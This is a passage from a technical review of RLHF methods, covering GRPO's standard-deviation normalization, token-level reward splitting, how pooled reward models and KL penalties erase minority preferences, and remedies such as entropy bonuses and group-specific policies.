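After subtracting the group's average reward, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two responses, scores of 0.51 and 0.49 become advantages of +1 and −1, and so do scores of 0.95 and 0.05. The two pairs therefore have equal weight in the policy update, even though on the Bradley-Terry scale the first margin corresponds to a 50.5% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred and the second to a 71% chance.

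*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, normalization keeps only the sign of the score difference, so GRPO maximizes the probability of beating a response from the previous policy by any margin. With very large groups, it maximizes the expected score divided by the standard deviation. If only two answers are possible, with a margin of m, and the policy gives the better one with probability p, the standard deviation is m · √(p(1 − p)). The normalized gap is then 1/√(p(1 − p)), which does not depend on m. This gap is 2 when p is 0.5 and 3.3 when p is 0.9, so the push toward the better answer grows as the policy concentrates on it, even if people prefer that answer only slightly.

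Dividing the reward by a different number for each prompt is equivalent to giving each prompt its own β. Bay and Yearick show how this shifts the weight between problems when answers are either right or wrong. Without the division, training maximizes the success rate p. With the division and large groups, training maximizes 2 · arcsin(√p), which weights a small gain in p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). A gain on a problem solved 5% of the time then counts 2.3 times as much as the same gain on a problem solved half the time. On Big-Math's 215,608 problems, the division raises the share of the weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. Matrenok and colleagues deliberately rescale by prompt to favour only the hard problems. In their theory, when the goal is success within four attempts, a correct answer is worth 2.9 if the final policy solves the problem 10% of the time and 0.004 if it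 solves it 90% of the time.

Right-or-wrong rewards limit how much dividing by a group's standard deviation can magnify differences in reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) notes that with at most 16 responses, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. Continuous scores have no such minimum, so the division can magnify a tiny difference without limit. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found a similar risk when they averaged people's answers to requests for recommendations. If only one of 40 people named a title, a list that included it could get the same advantage as a list with a title that all 40 had named. One training run with averaged rewards diverged, but another with better control of list length went well, and Li and colleagues treat the 40-fold amplification as a worst case. Scaling by the standard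 deviation of the whole batch avoids this amplification.

With learned rewards, small differences are often noise. The division gives prompts whose reward differences are mostly noise as much weight as prompts with clear differences, though it doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise within a prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given level of noise, the error in a prompt's gradient estimate then grows as reward variance falls, at least in inverse proportion. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division from GRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 48.7% to 52.6% and slightly increased the variety of answers. In mathematics, where a program checked the answers, removing the division made little difference.

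The division can still be useful. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, none of the model's answers were correctly formatted, compared with 76% under standard GRPO. Normalizing each reward separately before combining them raised the rate to 81%. Developers who remove the division therefore need another way to keep small but important rewards from being outweighed by larger ones.

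### Spreading one score over many tokens

The methods so far change the score of a whole response. Others divide that score among the response's tokens, so that training can reinforce some parts more than others. Chen and colleagues describe several earlier ways to do this. One uses the reward model's attention weights, which may not reflect what caused the score. Another uses Shapley values from game theory, which credit each token with its average marginal contribution but can pick up the reward model's noise. A third trains a separate network to judge tokens.

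Many of these methods, including the S2T-RLHF method of Chen and colleagues, keep the sum of the parts equal to the original score. This guarantees less than potential-based shaping does. Suppose a policy has written its first sentence and must choose between two endings. With the first ending, the whole response scores 1, and the method credits 0.8 to the opening sentence and 0.2 to the ending. With the second, the response scores 0.8, all credited to the ending. Reinforcement learning normally credits a choice only with the rewards that come after it, so training favours the second ending, 0.8 to 0.2, even though the whole response scores lower.

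The problem arises because the opening sentence's share of the reward depends on what follows it. Potential-based shaping fixes the reward for the opening before the policy chooses the ending, so the first ending keeps its lead of 0.2. A method could do this by scoring the unfinished response after every sentence and using the change in score as the reward, provided that the last reward brings the total to the original score. However, reward models learn from complete responses, so their scores for fragments may be inaccurate, which would slow learning without changing the best policy.

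S2T-RLHF calculates its shares from the complete response, and all of them are positive. Chen and colleagues intend the shares to be balanced across sentences, so that no important sentence goes unrewarded. The method uses the shares to scale the response's advantage, so a false sentence still gets some positive credit if the response is better than average. If the response is worse than average, training discourages every sentence, including the best one.

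## How minority and strongly held preferences are lost

Preferences can disappear from a policy's behaviour even if the reward model fits its data perfectly and nobody reshapes its scores. This can happen when one reward model is trained on judgments from people who disagree, when training concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring answer, or when the KL penalty preserves the reference policy's tendencies.

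### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from answer X and nothing from answer Y, while the other 40% gain 5 from Y and nothing from X. If everyone picks the answer that benefits them, X wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it 0.405 higher. But the average benefit of X is 0.6, compared with 2.0 for Y. The reward model has no information about who made each choice or how much it mattered to that person.

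*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context. Its example is a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This helps most users slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

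The same study proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes that every pair is equally common in the data and that each response can have its own score. At the best fit, each response's predicted total wins equal its actual total. A higher score means more predicted wins, so responses with more actual wins have higher scores.

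The Borda count can differ from majority rule. Suppose 51% of people rank three answers P, Q, R, another 40% rank them Q, R, P, and 9% rank them Q, P, R. A majority prefers P to Q (51% to 49%) and to R (60% to 40%). But everyone prefers Q to R, which gives Q an average win rate of 74.5%, compared with 55.5% for P. The reward model therefore ranks Q first and predicts that about 64% of people prefer it to P. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, although here Q is arguably the better compromise, since 40% of people rank P last and nobody ranks Q last.

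People can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If P's supporters claimed to like Q least, Q's average win rate would fall to 49% and P would come first.

Pooling does less damage if people's choices are noisy. In the X and Y example, suppose each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the benefits as scores. The 60% who prefer X then choose it only 73% of the time, while the 40% who prefer Y choose it more than 99% of the time. X wins 44% of the comparisons overall, so the reward model correctly ranks Y first. If all the benefits were more than about 1.6 times as large, people would choose more consistently and X would come first again.

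Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. They also proved that no method can always recover that ranking from comparisons alone. They warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they don't conclude that strong preferences should always count for more.

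Richer data would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types of annotators, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. InstructGPT's labelers produced such rankings, but the reward model's loss splits each ranking into pairs.

### How much average benefit pooling can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss. It assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. To find a method's distortion, divide the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy the method produces, then take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people may get, on average, only half the utility they could have had.

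In their model, a person with utilities u and v for two answers chooses the first with probability σ(c · (u − v)), where c measures how consistently people choose the answer they value more. (The paper calls this number β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

however many people take part. This is 1.08 at c = 1, 2.53 at c = 5 and 5.00 at c = 10.

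The limit exists because the logistic curve flattens. At c = 5, a utility difference of 0.1 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 62%, and a difference of 1 raises it to 99%. The second difference is ten times as large but shifts the probability only about four times as far. Suppose 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the other 80% value that answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. That answer then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as every other answer does, so it can hardly be identified from the data, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

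The next table gives the bounds for large c.

| Method | No limit on KL divergence | Policy must stay within a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | about c/2 | about c/2 |
| Nash learning | about c/2 | about c/2 |
| RLHF | at least about c, at most of order c² | grows at least exponentially with c |

Nash learning compares responses head to head instead of scoring them, and looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average. Its guarantee follows because the policy with the highest average utility is one of those the chosen policy must at least match. But Nash learning doesn't protect minorities as such. If one answer beats every other by 51 to 49 and there is no KL limit, the policy always gives that answer.

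The exponential growth in RLHF's distortion comes from a case in which the reward model learns about two answers mainly through comparisons with a third. At c = 10, suppose nearly everyone values answer H at 1, F at 0.1 and G at 0, while 2 people in 10,000 value only G. H beats both F and G almost every time, but because of the minority, G beats H slightly more often than F does. If nearly all comparisons involve H, the reward model ranks G above F. If the reference policy almost never gives H, the KL limit keeps the trained policy from choosing it, so training favours G, even though F's average utility is about 500 times G's. Gölz and colleagues show that for some ways of selecting pairs, the distortion has no limit.

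These are worst cases, and the exponential one occurs only when there is a large mismatch between the compared responses and those the reference policy gives. Gölz and colleagues do not determine how high RLHF's distortion can get when the two match.

### From a narrow majority to a single answer

Without a KL penalty, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, so even a 51 to 49 split in human preferences leads to the same answer every time. The reward model's scores for the two answers differ by only 0.04, which reflects the near tie, but maximization ignores the size of the difference.

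A KL penalty reduces this effect, but much of it remains at the usual penalty strengths. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the trained policy's odds of giving one rather than the other are the odds that people prefer it, raised to the power 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the best policy gives the majority's answer.

| People's split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
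|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. They also point out that the effect extends beyond opinions, since training can make the policy use one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people have no strong preference between them.

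### Preference collapse

Raising β to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the trained policy's odds between two answers are then people's odds multiplied by the reference policy's odds. This can cause the preference collapse described earlier, even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 80% of people prefer the second of two answers, and the reference policy gives the first 99 times as often as the second. At β = 1, the trained policy's odds for the second answer are 4 × 1/99, so it gives that answer 4% of the time. At β = 0.1, it gives the second answer 99.99% of the time. A β of about 0.23 would give the correct 80%, but a pair with different reference odds would need a different β.

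*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* shows that replacing KL with other divergences in the same family doesn't remove the reference policy's influence. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one of two sampled responses nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of one half, a 10-token response is about 1,000 times as likely as a 20-token one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of lost opinions, since a policy can express the same view in many wordings.

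### Matching the policy to people's choices

The remedy in the same study is to make each answer's probability proportional to exp(r). Training leads to this policy if developers replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and maximize

E[r(x, y)] + H(π).

The policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.58, 0.25 and 0.17. The ratios of A to B (70 to 30) and B to C (60 to 40) match how people chose between them. With a KL penalty at β = 1, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.27 and 0.30.

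The study also proves that entropy is essentially the only regularizer of its kind that achieves this. Suppose the regularizer adds R(π) to the score of an answer with probability π. At the best policy, r + R(π) + π · R′(π) must be the same for every answer. The matching policy has r = log π plus a constant, so the derivative of π · R(π) must be −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π,

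and the two constants have no effect on the best policy. The average of −log π is the entropy.

The policy matches people's preferences only if the weight on the entropy is exactly 1, so the match depends on the scale of the reward. If a regularizer halves all the margins, the policy gives A and B in a 60 to 40 ratio instead of 70 to 30. Developers who want to match people's preferences therefore need a calibrated reward model, not just one that ranks responses correctly.

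Because the plain entropy bonus could produce unreadable text, the experiments applied it only to responses with high enough probability under the reference policy and kept the KL penalty for the rest. The study measured success by preference matching divergence, which is the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two sampled responses and the reward model's predicted preference between them, averaged over prompts. This divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

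A divergence of 1.57 is still large. A policy would have the same divergence if it always gave the response that the reward model predicted only 21% of people would prefer. The improvement depends on the settings. At β = 0.1, the divergence on Llama-2-7B fell only from 1.53 to 1.33. In the run that reached 1.57, responses grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average and the measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so the policy matched preferences on pairs better without producing more varied text.

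Slocum and colleagues keep a link to the reference policy but give it a separate weight. They split the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a charge with weight β for responses that the reference policy finds unlikely. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.57, 0.25 and 0.18, almost an exact match. The policy still rarely produces text that is very unlikely under the reference policy. With an ordinary KL penalty and β = 0.1, the policy produces A 99.97% of the time.

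Fine-tuning Mistral-7B on human preferences with a version of this method made chat responses more varied, with less loss of quality than raising the sampling temperature. The best results came from settings between the ordinary penalty and full matching, because quality fell as α approached 1. Entropy bonuses can also be hard to tune. In pilot runs for *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025), training with one collapsed after about 70 steps, so the researchers rewarded diversity directly instead.

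### Serving groups separately

A system that knows something about its users can give them different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. The groups may overlap, so a user can be both a parent and a coffee expert. The method keeps a separate distribution over answers for each group and answers each user from a weighted mix of their groups' distributions. With enough data, every group gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means no loss.

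The researchers tested the method on two sets of ratings. In the first, 3,369 people rated four coffees. In the second, a language model playing sixteen personas rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", and the researchers combined each persona's ratings into artificial respondents, for a total of 1,497. Each respondent in the training data, human or artificial, contributed one simulated comparison. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group. A value of 1.28 means the best single mix of answers for that group would have given it 28% more benefit.

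| Policy | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning, same policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Group-specific algorithm with a single group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Untrained, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that served everyone the same mix raised average benefit above the untrained policy's but lowered it for several groups, so their worst-served group did worse than with no training.

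These tests used a few fixed options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. The method protects only groups that developers name in advance and that the system can recognize. Smaller groups also need more data, with a group that makes up 1% of users needing about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%.

Another approach is to let users ask for the perspective they want. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that one-sided training makes models worse at following such requests. They trained models toward one side of six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism over collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. The models soon chose the trained side by default, including on topics not in the training data. With more training or weaker regularization,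 they also became less able to follow explicit instructions to take the other side.

Most of these failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested view. Fine-tuning only on recognition restored much of the lost ability and mostly left the default unchanged. The training signal was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much deployed models have lost. But it does show that later instructions may not bring back a view that training has suppressed.

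Dierking and colleagues also propose that developers set a target for how often each perspective appears, instead of letting the comparison data determine it. Their method maximizes reward while keeping the policy close to that target, and it still favours the highest-scoring responses within each perspective.

### Should a policy mirror opinion?

The argument for mirroring the spread of human preferences is strongest when people use a model to learn what others think. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other options. A model that gives the majority's answer 99% of the time misrepresents that survey and may reinforce the dominant view. Variety also helps on hard problems. If 60% of preferred solutions use one method and 40% use another, a model that tries only the first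 will keep failing on a problem that needs the second.

Disagreement in the data may, however, be error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their training data, and that much of this is probably random noise. Where disagreement is noise, favouring the majority cancels individual mistakes, whereas matching reproduces them. In the A, B, C example, the matching policy gives C one time in six, although 78% of people prefer A to C. Even *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* calls for matching only where the answer depends on opinion.

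Matching also doesn't give each person the answer that person prefers. The next table compares four policies in the X and Y example.

| Policy | Average benefit | People who get the answer they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.6 | 60% |
| X 60% of the time, Y 40% | 1.16 | 52% |
| Always Y | 2.0 | 40% |
| X or Y according to the user's group | 2.6 | 100% |

Giving each answer in proportion to its support satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer, because people often get the answer the other group prefers. It raises average benefit here only because the minority has so much more at stake. Always giving the minority's answer, Y, would raise it further, but comparisons alone may not show that Y is best. Using information about the user to choose an answer does better than any fixed policy, if that information is available and people are comfortable with its use.

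Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, reaches a similar conclusion from economic theory. Building one weighting of preferences into a model helps if the goal is stable, but makes the model less flexible if users' goals differ or change. Leaving the weighting until later works only if people can apply it well, and building it in can be better when applying it later takes too much effort.

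*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the responses people prefer from the responses they would write, and a policy could mirror either. If a policy starts from the distribution of human responses, optimizing a preference reward changes that distribution unless the reward is the same for every response people give. In the study's tests, scores that identified human-written text hardly predicted which responses people preferred. A policy that matches people's choices between responses may therefore poorly imitate what people write.

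The case for giving the best answer is stronger when the question is factual or one answer is clearly better. On contested questions, a single answer can mention several views, so every user sees some of the variety that matching spreads across many users.

### Why average scores hide the loss

If a change in training gives 90% of users a gain of 0.1 and the other 10% a loss of 0.5, the average still rises by 0.04. Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. If people split 90 to 10 on every pair, a reward model that always predicts the majority's choice matches 90% of the choices, which is the highest accuracy possible.

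Reporting results by group shows when a minority's preferences have been lost. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), for example, gives separate scores and win rates for the minority and the majority as the minority's share of the data varies. Reporting by group requires developers to know which group each person belongs to, and it can still miss a subgroup that nobody thought to label.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a check that needs no group labels. Their reward model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses explains. A low r² suggests that something missing from the data, such as who made the choice, affects people's judgments. In a test on data where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the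 harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined without labels. A low r² doesn't show whether the cause is different values, different instructions or carelessness, so someone still has to read the responses with the widest distributions.

A reward model that passes these checks can still train a policy that gives only one answer, so the policy needs its own test. Developers can sample many responses to the same prompt and compare how often each view appears with how often people hold it. Repeated sampling also reveals lost variety in problem solving. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which training raised the share of problems a model solved in one attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in many attempts.

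To find out whether a policy can still express a view that it no longer expresses by default, developers can prompt it to argue for that view, and separately test whether it recognizes answers that express it. They should test free-form writing as well as multiple choice, because Dierking and colleagues found that some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words. That ability also declined with further training.
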